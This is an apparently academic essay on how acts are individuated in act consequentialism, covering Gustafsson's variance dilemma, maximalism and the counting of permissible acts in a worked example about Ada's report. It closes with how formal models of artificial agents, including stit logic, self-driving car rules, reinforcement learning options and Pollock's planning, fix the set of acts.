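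Gustafsson proposed combinative consequentialism in 2014, partly to handle cases where the timing of an intention matters. The theory compares whole combinations of acts. A combination qualifies only if the agent can do all the acts in it without doing any others. Giving A is not a complete combination by itself, because Dr. Singh must also either give B or not give it. She has four combinations, with values of 3, 1, 1 and 2. Whether each single act is right or wrong then depends on the combinations.

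| Act | Least specific invariably optimal act | Best act she can intend | Best combination of acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both drugs | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Give A | No status | Required as a part of giving both | Required as a part of giving both |
| Give neither | Not obligatory | Wrong | Wrong |

The last two columns match what a maximalist would say, and Campbell Brown has argued that Gustafsson's theory is consistent with maximalism. Cohen and Timmerman find the argument persuasive. It is plausible if doing several acts together always counts as a further act, as in Brown's account of how acts fit together, because doing everything in a complete combination is then a maximal act. Gustafsson regards his theory and maximalism as different. He also notes that an agent does something wrong under combinative consequentialism if and only if she does something wrong under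 the binary view, so the ways to avoid all wrongdoing are the same under both.

None of the verdicts in the table depends on what Dr. Singh will do. Only the value of giving one drug, considered apart from the other, changes with what she does. Carlson's test excludes this value by checking whether an act would be optimal in every case, and the other two theories never use it.

Invariance is harder to guarantee in general. According to Gustafsson, most proposed solutions to the problem of alternatives violate it, and he cites Bykvist for the claim that Carlson's theory does too. He lists combinative consequentialism only as a possible exception. Bykvist described a case in which what an agent does affects which acts count as her alternatives but not which acts she can do. A theory that allows this can violate invariance even if every outcome stays fixed. Gustafsson thinks it more plausible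 that the acts an agent can do determine her alternatives.

### Every act wrong if done

The reply to Carlson assumed that the agent could find a course of action that involved no wrongdoing. In 2019 Gustafsson argued that objective act consequentialism doesn't guarantee even this. Under the requirement he calls *satisfiability*, whenever an agent has finitely many acts open to her, at least one of them would not be wrong if she did it. The restriction to finitely many acts sets aside cases where every act has a better alternative, such as choosing how many days to spend in heaven.

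Gustafsson holds that satisfiability is more important than invariance. Even if verdicts shift with what the agent does, she can still comply with morality as long as some act would not be wrong if she did it. If whatever she did would be wrong, the theory seems unable to guide her. Bykvist had proposed a similar but stronger requirement in 2007.

In Gustafsson's example, you choose between investment banking and voluntary work, and all later choices are beyond your present control. Because you are selfish, you will become a banker, get rich and do little good with the money. You would do more good as a volunteer, so becoming a banker is wrong.

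But if you had chosen voluntary work, you would have done so because you were already a more altruistic person. An altruist who went into banking would have given away a great deal of money and done more good than any volunteer. So if you had become a volunteer, that would have been wrong too.

The general version has two acts, *a* and *b*, and three possible worlds. The first is the actual world. The second is the closest world to the first in which you do *b*, and the third is the closest world to the second in which you do *a*.

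| | First world (actual) | Second world | Third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you do | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

1. In the actual world, *a* has a value of 1. If you did *b*, the outcome would have a value of 2. So *a* is wrong.
2. If you did *b*, you would be in the second world, where *b* has a value of 2. In that world it is true that if you had done *a*, the outcome would have had a value of 3. So *b* would be wrong.
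3. You can do only *a* or *b*. So whatever you did would be wrong.

You can't bring about the third world by doing *a*, because doing *a* gives you the actual world, which has a value of 1. The third world is only what you would have missed if you had done *b*.

As things stand, *b* is right and *a* is wrong, but *b* would stop being right if you did it. Gustafsson calls this a *variance dilemma*. It involves no conflict of obligations. Choosing a different alternative-set doesn't help, because there are only two acts and they exclude each other. The binary view, maximalism and combinative consequentialism all compare *a* with *b*, and all change their verdict on *b* if you do it. Combinative consequentialism therefore satisfies invariance only where the values of the combinations don't depend on what you do.

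Carlson's theory has this problem too. In the actual world, no act is invariably optimal, since *b* is optimal if you do *a*, and *a* is optimal if you do *b*. But suppose you did *b*, and that in the third world *b* would again have a value of 2. Then, from the second world, *a* would be optimal whichever act you did, and so obligatory. Whether *a* is obligatory thus depends on what you do.

It is less clear that you would be left without guidance. If you know all this, you know that *b* would produce an outcome worth 2 and *a* one worth 1, which is a good reason to do *b*. You can't avoid acting wrongly, but someone who mainly wants to bring about good outcomes can accept that more easily than someone who refuses ever to act wrongly.

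A defender might weaken satisfiability to require only that some act would not be wrong if you did it *in the very situation you are in*, and count situations as different whenever their outcomes differ. Act consequentialism meets this requirement, because doing *b* in a situation where *a* has a value of 1 would not be wrong. Gustafsson answers that if you did *b*, you would not be in that situation, so you still could not comply.

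He also proposes a stronger requirement, that some act would leave the agent having done nothing wrong at all. Hamlet's case shows why one might want this. Under the binary view, if Hamlet died, his dying would not be wrong, which is enough for ordinary satisfiability, but he would also wrongly fail to marry.

### Splitting the act in two

One can resist the argument by denying that the banker's acts in the first and third worlds are the same act. On a fine-grained view of acts, or on Davidson's early view that events with different effects are different events, we can replace *a* with *a*′, which you do in the first world, and *a*″, which you do in the third. The outcome of *a*″ is the best of all, so *a*″ would not be wrong if you did it.

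Gustafsson thinks this fails because you cannot do *a*″ in the actual world, where your only options are *a*′ and *b*. There, *a*′ is wrong because *b* is better (2 against 1). If you did *b*, your options would be *a*″ and *b*, and *b* would be wrong because *a*″ would be better (3 against 2). Dividing the acts more finely renames them but doesn't change how the options compare.

By stipulation, once you do *a*, nothing else under your control determines whether the first world or the third is actual. A selfish person can choose banking, but choosing it can't make him have been generous all along. If it could, banking generously would be a third option from the start, and he could comply by taking it.

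Portmore would object that a selfish person may be able to start caring about others by responding to their reasons, and his account counts attitudes we can form in that way among our options. This reply might work for the banker example, but it wouldn't save the theory, because Gustafsson needs only some difference between the two worlds that the agent doesn't control. In another version of his example, if you had volunteered, you would have believed that selfish people enjoy helping others, but you don't believe it now.

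Splitting the act also means giving up the assumption that what you do never affects what you can do, which lets Gustafsson construct a simpler case. Suppose you can do only *a* or *b*, and *b* is better. If you did *b*, you could also have done a third act, *c*, which is better than both. Then *a* is wrong, and *b* would be wrong if you did it, even though no act's outcome changes.

### What the argument assumes about counterfactuals

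Gustafsson relies on a standard account of what would have happened, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To find out what would happen if you did *b*, we look at the closest possible world in which you do it, meaning the one most like the actual world in the relevant respects. Three further assumptions do most of the work:

- People can sometimes do things they don't in fact do.
- For each act you can do, there is exactly one closest world in which you do it.
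- If you had acted otherwise, something before your choice would also have been different, and the closest world in which you then do the original act need not be the actual world.

The uniqueness assumption is the familiar assumption of counterfactual determinism. Hájek would reject it, and the three-worlds case relies on it more than most examples do, because the case requires a fact, at a world where you do *b*, about what would have happened if you had done *a*. But Gustafsson can use probabilities instead. If the figures 1, 2 and 3 are expected values, and *a* would have had better prospects if you had done *b*, the same two comparisons still make each act wrong.

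The remaining assumption is easier to attack. Gustafsson supports it with soft determinism, the view that our choices have sufficient prior causes but we can sometimes act otherwise. On that view, if you had done *b*, either the past or a law of nature would have been different. A world where you do *a* may then resemble the second world more closely than the actual world does. A critic could measure closeness by keeping everything fixed up to the moment of choice and allowing only a tiny miracle that changes the choice. The closest world to the second world in which you do *a* is then the actual one, worth 1, so the argument fails.

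Gustafsson objects that this would leave you in an incoherent state of mind. You would choose *b* against your own judgment, while all your beliefs and desires still favored *a*, and he thinks it implausible to assess *b* by imagining such a choice. If we require a coherent state of mind, the example still works, because the second world can be psychologically closer to the third than to the first.

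This objection is weaker than it looks. People often act against their own judgment, and Professor Procrastinate may well be one of them. A selfish person who wonders what would happen if he volunteered might reasonably picture himself doing it reluctantly, with his character unchanged. If even reluctant volunteering would do more good than his banking career, then volunteering is right, and would still be right if he did it.

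## How the level of detail changes the number of permissible acts

The choice between banking and voluntary work raised a problem with only two acts, so describing those acts in more detail couldn't help. But when an act has several versions, the level of detail can change which acts are permissible and how many. To see how, we can keep the facts and values fixed and change only the list of acts we compare.

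### Ada's report

Ada can send a report with its supporting data (value 10), send it without the data (value 2), or not send it (value 6). If she sent the report, she would leave out the data, although she could include it. An actualist therefore assigns sending the report a value of 2. The case has the same structure as Gustafsson's first example about Hamlet, with sending in place of living and including the data in place of marrying Ophelia.

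If we compare only sending the report and not sending it, not sending (6) is permissible and sending (2) is wrong. If we list sending with data and sending without data separately, only sending with data is permissible. Each list contains exactly one permissible act, but whether we should send the report depends on which list we use.

Now suppose Ada can use any of *k* fonts, and the choice makes no difference to anyone. She has *k* ways of sending the report with data, *k* ways of sending it without, and the option of not sending it, for a total of 2*k* + 1 acts. The *k* acts that include the data tie at 10, so all of them are permissible. With 50 fonts, 50 of the 101 acts are permissible. But if one font is slightly easier to read and adds 0.001 to the value of any report that uses it, only one of the 101 acts is permissible.

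| Acts compared | Number of acts | Permissible acts | Number permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send, or don't send | 2 | Not sending | 1 |
| Send in each font, or don't send | *k* + 1 | Not sending | 1 |
| Send with data, send without data, or don't send | 3 | Sending with data | 1 |
| Send with or without data in each font, or don't send | 2*k* + 1 | Sending with data in any font | *k* |
| The same acts, with one font better by 0.001 | 2*k* + 1 | Sending with data in the better font | 1 |

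The second row assumes that Ada would omit the data whichever font she used. Each way of sending the report then has a value of 2, and not sending it is still best.

The proportion of acts that are permissible is no more informative than the number. Bergström's conditions require the acts on a list to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, but not to be equally detailed. Suppose there are 98 equally good fonts. If we mention the font only for reports with data, the list has 100 acts, and 98 of them are permissible. If we mention it only for reports without data, the list again has 100 acts, but only one is permissible, even though Ada can do the same things in both cases.

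### Three effects of adding detail

The changes in the table have three different causes:

- Detail can reveal a better version of an act. Listing the data separately brings in an act with a value of 10 and makes not sending wrong.
- It can multiply equivalent versions. Listing equally good fonts turns one permissible act into *k* permissible acts.
- It can break a tie. Once one font is better by 0.001, using any other font is wrong.

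Adding detail to the list of acts matters most when it reveals a better way to send the report, because this changes whether Ada should send it. As with the walk, this happens only because she wouldn't choose the better version herself. The list must also include the right detail. If it distinguishes a thousand fonts but doesn't mention the data, it still implies that she shouldn't send the report.

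Adding equivalent versions of the act doesn't change Ada's main decision. She should still send the report with the data, and the extra acts differ only in how she does so. It may seem odd for a maximalist to start from such specific acts. *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Reasons* (Portmore 2016) considers a similar worry about someone who can relieve stress by doing anything with his hands, such as sculpting in clay. His reason to sculpt seems to come from his reason to work with his hands, not the other way round. Portmore replies that maximalism derives the reason to work with his hands from a reason to do some maximal act that includes it, not from the reason to sculpt. Likewise, Ada may send the report with the data because at least one complete way of doing so is permissible, so she would still be permitted to send it if only one of the 50 fonts were available.

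The number of equivalent versions also depends on how we define a maximal act. If there are 50 equally good fonts, Ada has 50 optimal maximal acts on the strict definition. On Portmore's looser definition, an act also counts as maximal if every act that entails it is equivalent to it. If we also allow acts such as sending the data in one of the first two fonts, then every selection of one or more fonts gives a different optimal maximal act, for a total of 2⁵⁰ − 1, or more than a quadrillion. Ada may still do the same things on either definition.

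Whether a small difference breaks a tie depends on the theory of value. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (Vallentyne 2006) describes a coarse theory with only three values: good for outcomes significantly better than the status quo, bad for those significantly worse, and neutral for everything else. On such a theory, an advantage of 0.001 usually wouldn't change an outcome's value, and many acts would tie for best. A theory that makes finer distinctions will seldom produce ties.

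In *Consequentialist Options*, Suikkanen argues that coarse values can't account for every choice that seems permissible. Ann and Ben are deciding between two television shows and don't mind which they watch. One would give them 12 units of pleasure and the other 9, and nothing else differs. It seems permissible to watch either. But if pleasure makes outcomes better, the three extra units must make the first outcome better. Likewise, if being easier to read is good at all, a maximizing theory requires Ada to use the more readable font.

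Adding detail can therefore increase the number of permissible acts at first and then reduce it to one. Each new distinction adds acts to the list, but also adds ways for them to differ slightly in value. Unless many of these distinctions make no difference to value, the most detailed list will usually have a single best act.

### Permissible acts that Ada can do together

So far, the acts on each list have been mutually exclusive. But maximalism and the binary view also apply to less specific acts, and these overlap. Leaving fonts aside, we can form six options from Ada's three courses of action: each course by itself, and doing one or the other of any two. This leaves out the trivial option of doing one of the three. The table below shows the verdict on each.

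| Option | Maximalism | Binary view if she doesn't send | Binary view if she sends with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send with data | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Send without data | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Not send | Wrong | Obligatory | Wrong |
| Send | Obligatory | Wrong | Obligatory |
| Avoid sending without data | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Avoid sending with data | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

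Every column has three permissible options, all of them obligatory, because the binary view compares each act only with its omission. Unless the two tie, one is permissible and the other is wrong, so exactly half of the options are permissible. The proportion would be the same even if sending the report without data would kill a thousand people.

Under maximalism, Ada does all three permissible options by sending the report with data. Whenever there is a unique best maximal act, doing it means doing every permissible act, because a less specific act is permissible only if the best maximal act entails it. Suppose there are ten fonts, one better than the rest, so that Ada has 21 fully specific courses of action. If any grouping of them counts as an option, then 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options include the best course and are permissible. She can do them all together, but only by sending the report with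 data in the best font. Each of these acts is also obligatory, so the additional permissible acts are more ways to describe what she must do and give her no additional choice.

Vallentyne says that if more than one act is permissible, each permissible act is optional. This is true when the acts exclude one another, but not in Ada's case, because sending and sending with data are both permissible and she isn't free to omit either.

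On the binary view, Ada, like Hamlet, can avoid all wrongdoing only by taking the best course, which is to send the report with data. This is true even if she isn't going to send the report. The view then seems to offer her more choice because it makes both not sending the report and sending it with data obligatory.

The binary view can also make her choice look too narrow. Suppose all the fonts are equally good and Ada sends the data in Garamond, but if she hadn't used Garamond, she would have sent nothing. Under the binary view, sending the data in Garamond is obligatory, since the outcome of sending nothing has a value of only 6. Yet she could have sent the same data in another font without doing anything wrong.

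We should therefore measure how much Ada can choose by counting the complete courses of action that involve no wrongdoing, not the permissible acts. There is one such course in the original case, *k* when the fonts are equally good, and one when one font is better than the others. These numbers are the same under both theories.

Suppose we instead value sending by its best version, as possibilists do. Portmore compares an agent's reasons for less specific acts in a similar way, by looking at the best maximal acts that include them. Sending the report then has a value of at least 10 on every list, and not sending it has a value of 6. Ada may therefore send the report at every level of detail, in keeping with the invariance result for possibilism, but the number of permissible acts still varies. One act is permissible if we compare sending with not sending, while *k* acts are permissible if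 we list *k* equally good fonts, even if we don't mention the data.

### Whether more permissible acts mean more freedom

Vallentyne defines moral freedom as the extent to which morality leaves people free to choose among the acts they can do, and measures it by the number of permissible acts. He objects that maximizing theories leave too little of it. According to common sense, we may choose from a wide range of acts, but a maximizing theory that makes fine distinctions in value usually permits only one.

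A maximizer could reply that Ada has plenty of moral freedom if fifty acts that differ only in font tie for best. This reply is too easy, because we could find the same freedom under almost any requirement by distinguishing acts according to a detail that doesn't matter.

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they try to measure liberty. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, quotes Isaiah Berlin's remark that possible actions are not "discrete entities like apples", which we could count. Onora O'Neill objected that we can make any set of liberties as numerous as any other by listing its members more specifically. We could also count the same liberty twice. Someone who is free to hit the bull's-eye is thereby free to hit the dartboard, and it would be a mistake to count these as two liberties. The million permissible acts in Ada's case result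 from the same mistake.

Garnett thinks we can solve these problems, but only if we count ignorance and physical incompetence as limits on liberty. In Ada's case, we then couldn't keep adding fonts forever, because at some point she couldn't tell them apart or select one on purpose, so *k* would have a definite value. But Garnett separates whether we can count liberties at all from whether the number captures what we care about. The liberty to vote for the party of one's choice may matter more than the liberty to buy one's favorite ice cream, even if each counts as one liberty.

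He also distinguishes being free to go to the park, which requires only one available way of getting there, from having freedom of movement, which requires a sufficient range of movements. A man in a straitjacket who can move only his little finger doesn't have freedom of movement, even if we list a thousand positions for the finger. Similarly, Ada is permitted to send the report if there is one permissible way to send it, but moral freedom in Vallentyne's sense seems to require a range of permissible acts that differ significantly.

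Describing the fonts gives Ada no new freedom, because she could already send the data in any of the fifty fonts without acting wrongly when we listed only three acts. By contrast, if her software had offered only one font, an update that added 49 more would have let her do things she couldn't do before. The longer list only includes a choice that the shorter one left out. That choice is real, since the fonts exclude one another and she may use any of them, but it is trivial.

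G. E. Moore's account of duty allows for choices between equally good acts. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore says that an absolute duty is "unique in respect of value". He takes this to mean that the act makes the whole world better than any alternative would, whereas a permissible act may tie with others. He rejects the reading that a dutiful act is the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable one, because that would have to be true of every dutiful act, and it can be true of only one thing.

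With fifty equally good fonts, none of the fully specific ways of sending the data is uniquely best. Each is permissible and none is a duty. But sending the report with data is better than any act incompatible with it, so it remains a duty, and Ada is free only to choose how to carry it out. Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) also allows for ties, with a note from 1884 explaining that he hadn't meant to rule out equally right alternatives.

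Joseph Raz thought such choices were normal. *Beyond Rationalism* (Bridges 2023) reports his view that someone facing a choice usually finds several responses supported by reasons, with none supported more strongly than the others. This needn't involve exact ties. Suppose Ada could send the report or spend the afternoon with a sick friend, and the two outcomes are incommensurable. Improving the report by 0.001 would break an exact tie, but here it needn't make sending the report better than visiting the friend. If it doesn't, she has a choice that doesn't depend on overlooking small differences.

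Suikkanen separates two complaints that consequentialism leaves us too little freedom. The first is that we usually have many permissible options, and the second is that some of them are less than the best we could do. In his example, Jill has finished breakfast and could go back to bed, watch television, visit her elderly parents or help at a homeless shelter. Most people think she may do any of these. Listing equally good fonts could answer the first complaint in a technical sense, but not the second, because Ada still may not keep the report to herself or even use a font that is very slightly worse.

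Suikkanen's own solution is based on the idea that being free to choose can make an outcome better. A poem may be more valuable because the poet chose its words to express her thoughts, and letting people make important decisions recognizes their ability to decide. He ranks an agent's options from best to worst by the value each would have if it were required. He then adds them to the permissible set one at a time, as long as doing the newly added option, with the larger set to choose from, would be at least as good as doing the worst option in the smaller set. For example, Jill's doing charity work would have a value of 200 if it were required. Going to Paris would have a value of only 150 if it were required, but 210 if she could choose between the two, so she may go to Paris.

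This proposal could permit Ada not to send the report, but it can't make the value of choosing depend only on the number of permissible acts. Suppose that having two permissible acts adds 5 to the value of whichever she does, and having three adds 7. If we ignore fonts, not sending has a value of 6 + 5 = 11 when it is one of two permissible acts. Sending with data would have a value of only 10 if it were required, so she may do either.

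If two equally good fonts are listed, sending the data in the second font has a value of 10 + 5 = 15, so both fonts are permissible. If not sending were the third permissible act, its value would be 6 + 7 = 13. That is less than 15, so not sending is wrong. Listing a second font has therefore removed Ada's permission not to send, which is absurd. Suikkanen says that the value of a choice depends heavily on context, including what the other options are, so he can avoid this result by giving no value to a choice between equivalent fonts. But then the differences between the options, rather than their number, explain why the choice is valuable.

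Other theories allow more freedom by denying that we must always do what is best. Vallentyne distinguishes reasons that help determine whether an act is permissible from reasons that only make it more desirable. For example, wrapping his wife's birthday present carefully would make her happier, but he isn't required to do it. If the better font's advantage gives Ada only the second kind of reason, she may use any of the fifty fonts.

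In *Précis*, Portmore ranks acts in two ways, by moral reasons and by all the agent's reasons, including self-interest. A maximal act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings. For example, someone with one dose of painkiller may either give it to a stranger with a mild headache or use it for her own worse headache, because the first is better morally and the second is better all things considered.

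Suppose that preparing the data would take Ada's whole weekend, so that sending the report is better morally but not sending it is better all things considered. She may do either. If we list fifty equally good fonts for the report, she has 51 permissible maximal acts, one for each font and one for not sending the report. If one font is better than the others by 0.001 on both rankings, she has only two, because using any other font is wrong. She may still keep her weekend however many fonts we list.

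## How formal models of artificial agents fix the set of acts

We could lengthen or shorten the list of Ada's acts as we liked. But anyone who builds a formal model of an artificial agent has to choose one list, because the model can't rank acts it doesn't contain. Logicians do this by dividing up the futures open to the agent, and designers of learning systems do it by listing what the system can do at each step. The philosopher John Pollock thought that a planning agent should compare plans rather than single acts.

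### Choices as sets of possible futures

Nuel Belnap and his colleagues developed a logic of "seeing to it that", or stit logic, which represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A point in the tree is a moment, and a complete path through it is a history. At each moment, the agent's choices divide the histories still open into cells that don't overlap. The agent acts by narrowing the open histories down to one cell. Chance, other agents and later choices settle which history in that cell becomes actual.

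An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every history in the cell she chooses. This is a demanding standard. In his review of John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Paul McNamara gives the example of someone who shoots a person when a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. None of the shooter's choices guaranteed a hit, so in this logic he didn't see to it that the bullet hit anyone.

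Every open history belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells automatically meet Bergström's two conditions. McNamara describes each cell as a complete action, so cells play much the same role as maximal acts. He notes that the theory has no analysis of less specific acts performed at a moment, such as calling someone. We can still describe those acts indirectly, as statements whose truth some cells guarantee and others don't.

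Horty used the cells to define what an agent ought to do:

1. Take each combination of choices that the other agents could make, and call it a state.
2. One cell dominates another if, in every state, all its histories are at least as good as all the other's, and the reverse isn't true.
3. A cell is optimal if no other cell dominates it.
4. The agent ought to see to it that *p* if and only if every optimal cell guarantees *p*.

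Suppose Ada's colleague may work late or go home, and that everything turns out better if he works late. The values are illustrative.

| Ada's choice | Colleague works late | Colleague goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Send with data | 10 | 5 |
| Don't send | 6 | 4 |
| Send without data | 2 | 1 |

Sending with data is better within each state (10 against 6, and 5 against 4), so it dominates both other choices and is the only optimal cell. The 5 for sending with data in one state is less than the 6 for not sending in the other, but Ada doesn't control which state she is in. She therefore ought to send the report with data. That cell also guarantees that she sends the report, so she ought to send it. Inheritance holds in general, because a cell that guarantees something also guarantees whatever follows from it.

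Suppose the modeler gives Ada only two cells, sending and not sending, and leaves the data to be settled later. If the colleague works late, sending could have a value of 10 or 2, and not sending has a value of 6. Neither cell dominates the other, so both are optimal and Ada has no obligation either way. In this framework, then, leaving out detail removes an obligation instead of reversing it. An actualist using the same short list would conclude that she ought not to send the report, but Horty's rule doesn't imply this because his models contain no fact about whether she would include the data.

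Horty compares cells instead of looking for the best history because reaching the best history may depend on more than the agent's choice. Suppose you can keep $5 or bet it on a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. In the best history you bet and win, but it doesn't follow that you ought to bet, since you can't guarantee winning. Neither choice dominates the other. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, another review of the book, finds the example convincing but points out that it counts only the gambler's money. If the bookmaker's money matters equally, all the outcomes are equally good. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with research that could produce either cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

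McNamara's main objection is that the rule yields too few obligations. Suppose you are obligated to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. Another driver could run a red light and kill you, and that history is worse than staying at home. Driving therefore doesn't dominate staying at home, so under the rule you aren't obligated to keep the appointment. This seems to me a serious problem, since almost anything worth doing could go wrong if other people behaved badly enough. Even so, *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) describes Horty's version as the most extensively studied of its kind, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) still represents an agent's choices by dividing possible worlds into separate classes.

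### Self-driving cars and a drone

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied Horty's rule to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for self-driving cars. They described acts at the level of detail used by the car's planner, which chooses acts such as changing lanes or turning right. A separate controller works out the steering, so different ways of steering through the same lane change don't count as different acts. Their conclusions therefore don't depend on how a particular car handles.

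The rule against hitting a car from behind shows how the length of an act matters. A car probably can't do anything at one moment that guarantees a whole journey without a collision. If it were obliged to guarantee this, it would violate the obligation repeatedly, and for trivial reasons. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore also consider an obligation not to deliberately ensure a collision. The car can meet this obligation by choosing any optimal act that leaves a collision-free future open, and its controller can then avoid collisions moment by moment.

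Their formal version also exposed a flaw in the proposal. Mobileye's rules make a car responsible only for collisions between itself and others. As formalized, the rules permit a car to help cause an accident between two other cars, for instance by braking repeatedly until the car behind it brakes and is hit by a third.

They also found that obligations don't always carry over from one moment to the next. Suppose an agent ought now to ensure that something is true at the next moment. If she acts suboptimally now, she may have no obligation to ensure it when that moment arrives. The obligation is guaranteed to carry over only if she acts optimally in the meantime.

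In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the same two researchers replaced dominance with expected value. In their example, an agent first chooses between *K*₁ and *K*₂. *K*₂ has an expected value of 7.5. *K*₁ leads to a second choice between a certain 7 and a gamble with an expected value of 6.8. The value of *K*₁ is the larger of these, 7, so *K*₂ is optimal.

If we raise the certain outcome from 7 to 10, *K*₁ becomes optimal. But *K*₁ alone doesn't guarantee the 10, because the agent could still take the gamble afterwards. If we consider only her first choice, she has no obligation to secure the 10. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add *strategic obligations*, under which an agent ought to ensure whatever every optimal policy ensures. A policy specifies what to do at every moment, including the second choice, so she ought to secure the 10.

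In one simulation, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds 70% of the time. The policy with the highest expected reward almost never avoids a children's playground. When the drone was required to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, the best method tested kept the policy close to that threshold, while expected reward fell from 142 to about 120. The requirement has to apply to the whole policy, because the chance that the drone avoids the playground after one move depends on its later moves.

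### Policies and multi-step options

The drone's world is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). The designer specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

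Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out two ways to value an action *a* in a state *s*:

- *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward from doing *a* and then following the policy π.
- *Q**(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward from doing *a* and then following the best policy.

If π is the policy the agent will follow, *Q*^π matches the actualist value of an act and *Q** matches the possibilist value. For Professor Procrastinate, who wouldn't write if she accepted, *Q*^π is higher for declining and *Q** is higher for accepting. Choosing the action with the highest *Q** in every state produces an optimal policy, which for her means accepting and then writing. This rule suits a designer who can set the whole policy. If the later part of the policy has a flaw that the designer can't yet correct, *Q*^π is a better prediction of the result of accepting.

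The actions on the designer's list may be very small, such as the twitch of a motor. Sutton and colleagues extended the framework to longer courses of action, which they called "options". Each option consists of a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when it stops. The option of opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door, has the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and stops when the door is open. A single action from the designer's list counts as an option that lasts one step.

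These multi-step options can make planning much faster. In one experiment, the agent had to find its way through four rooms to a doorway. Two rounds of calculation gave accurate values for every position when the agent had options for walking to each doorway, but covered only positions near the goal when it had single steps. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone couldn't solve the task, because they led only to doorways.

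A route can also be optimal relative to a restricted list of options even though the agent's basic movements allow a shorter one. In another experiment, the agent could move 0.01 units in any direction, and the best route took 425 steps. When it could choose only among options for travelling all the way to one of seven landmarks, the best route took 600 steps.

Sutton and colleagues proved that letting the agent interrupt an option whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing can improve such a policy. In the landmark experiment, this reduced the route to 474 steps. The agent still chose from the same list of destinations, but it could now change course before reaching the one it had chosen.

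Designers of agents based on language models face a similar choice of unit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a hierarchy that runs from the whole episode through turns and segments to single tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, compare three possibilities:

- If each token is an action, an episode can contain thousands of actions, and it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed.
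- If each complete response is an action, the designer can reward separate turns, but some efficient training methods become impractical over many turns.
- If the whole interaction is one action, those methods work again, but every turn gets the same credit and the model has no incentive to finish quickly.

Liu and colleagues tested these differences in eight simulated environments. GRPO, a training method that gives every turn the same credit, worked reasonably well on tasks with a single turn. It did worse in a number-guessing game and in Sudoku, where separate turns earned separate rewards. Their own method, which assigns credit turn by turn, roughly matched or beat GRPO in all eight. In the guessing game, the model had to find a number between 1 and 50. When later rewards counted for less, it learned to halve the remaining range with each guess, which is the fastest strategy. These results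 concern the best unit for learning, which may be a poor unit for judging right and wrong.

The number of actions can also change without any change in behavior. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) counts each generated token as a decision and aims to reduce the number of decisions without changing what the agent does. A count of the agent's permissible or impermissible acts would change too, so we would learn little from it, just as we learned little about Ada's freedom by counting her fonts.

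### Pollock's case for plans

In *The logical foundations of decision-theoretic planning in autonomous agents*, Pollock starts from the idea of an alternative that classical decision theory takes for granted. He argues that an agent must often choose actions in groups, so the proper objects of rational choice are plans. His example of such an agent is a rover exploring a largely unknown planet.

Suppose the rover can photograph a ridge and can send a picture to Earth. Each act uses one unit of power, and the picture would be worth 7 if it arrived. Taking the photograph has a value of −1 if the rover isn't going to send anything, and switching on the transmitter has a value of −1 if it isn't going to take the photograph. Neither act is worth doing when judged separately against what the rover would otherwise do, but together they have a value of 5. This resembles the case of the two drugs.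 A rover that compared whole plans would take the photograph and send it.

A maximalist would agree so far, and would tell the rover to find the best complete course of action. Pollock disagrees. Pollock, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, gives two reasons why we can't rank plans simply by their expected values:

- Plans differ in scope. A plan for the whole day may have a higher value than a plan for the next hour only because it includes more, even if it wastes the first hour.
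- Plans interact with plans the agent has already adopted. A drive to the ridge is worth less if the rover needs the same battery charge for drilling.

He also argues that the search for optimal plans is completely intractable in the real world. His alternative, *locally global planning*, combines everything the agent intends to do into a single master plan. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, proposes to judge a new plan by what it contributes to the master plan. If *M* is the master plan and *P* the new plan, the contribution is

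*v*(*M* with *P*) − *v*(*M*).

This solves the problem of scope, because both terms cover everything the agent intends to do. It also accounts for the battery, since a drive that prevents the drilling contributes less. But the rover only looks for ways to improve its master plan, and a plan it can't easily improve may still be far from the best one available. So a locally global planner usually can't tell whether its plan is permissible under act consequentialism.

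Pollock claims that optimality can't even be defined for plans, which is a stronger claim than that optimal plans are hard to find. A maximalist can reply that an agent has limited control for a limited time, so its complete courses of action all cover the same period and can be compared. This answers the problem of scope in principle, but it doesn't help a rover that has to decide before it could list those courses.

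### What happens when acts get shorter

Reinforcement learning also shows what happens when a designer makes each act very brief. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, studied systems that choose an action at regular intervals, such as 10 or 50 times a second. Let δ be the length of the interval, and let *V*(*s*) be the value of following the current policy from state *s*. They proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions,

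*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + *O*(δ),

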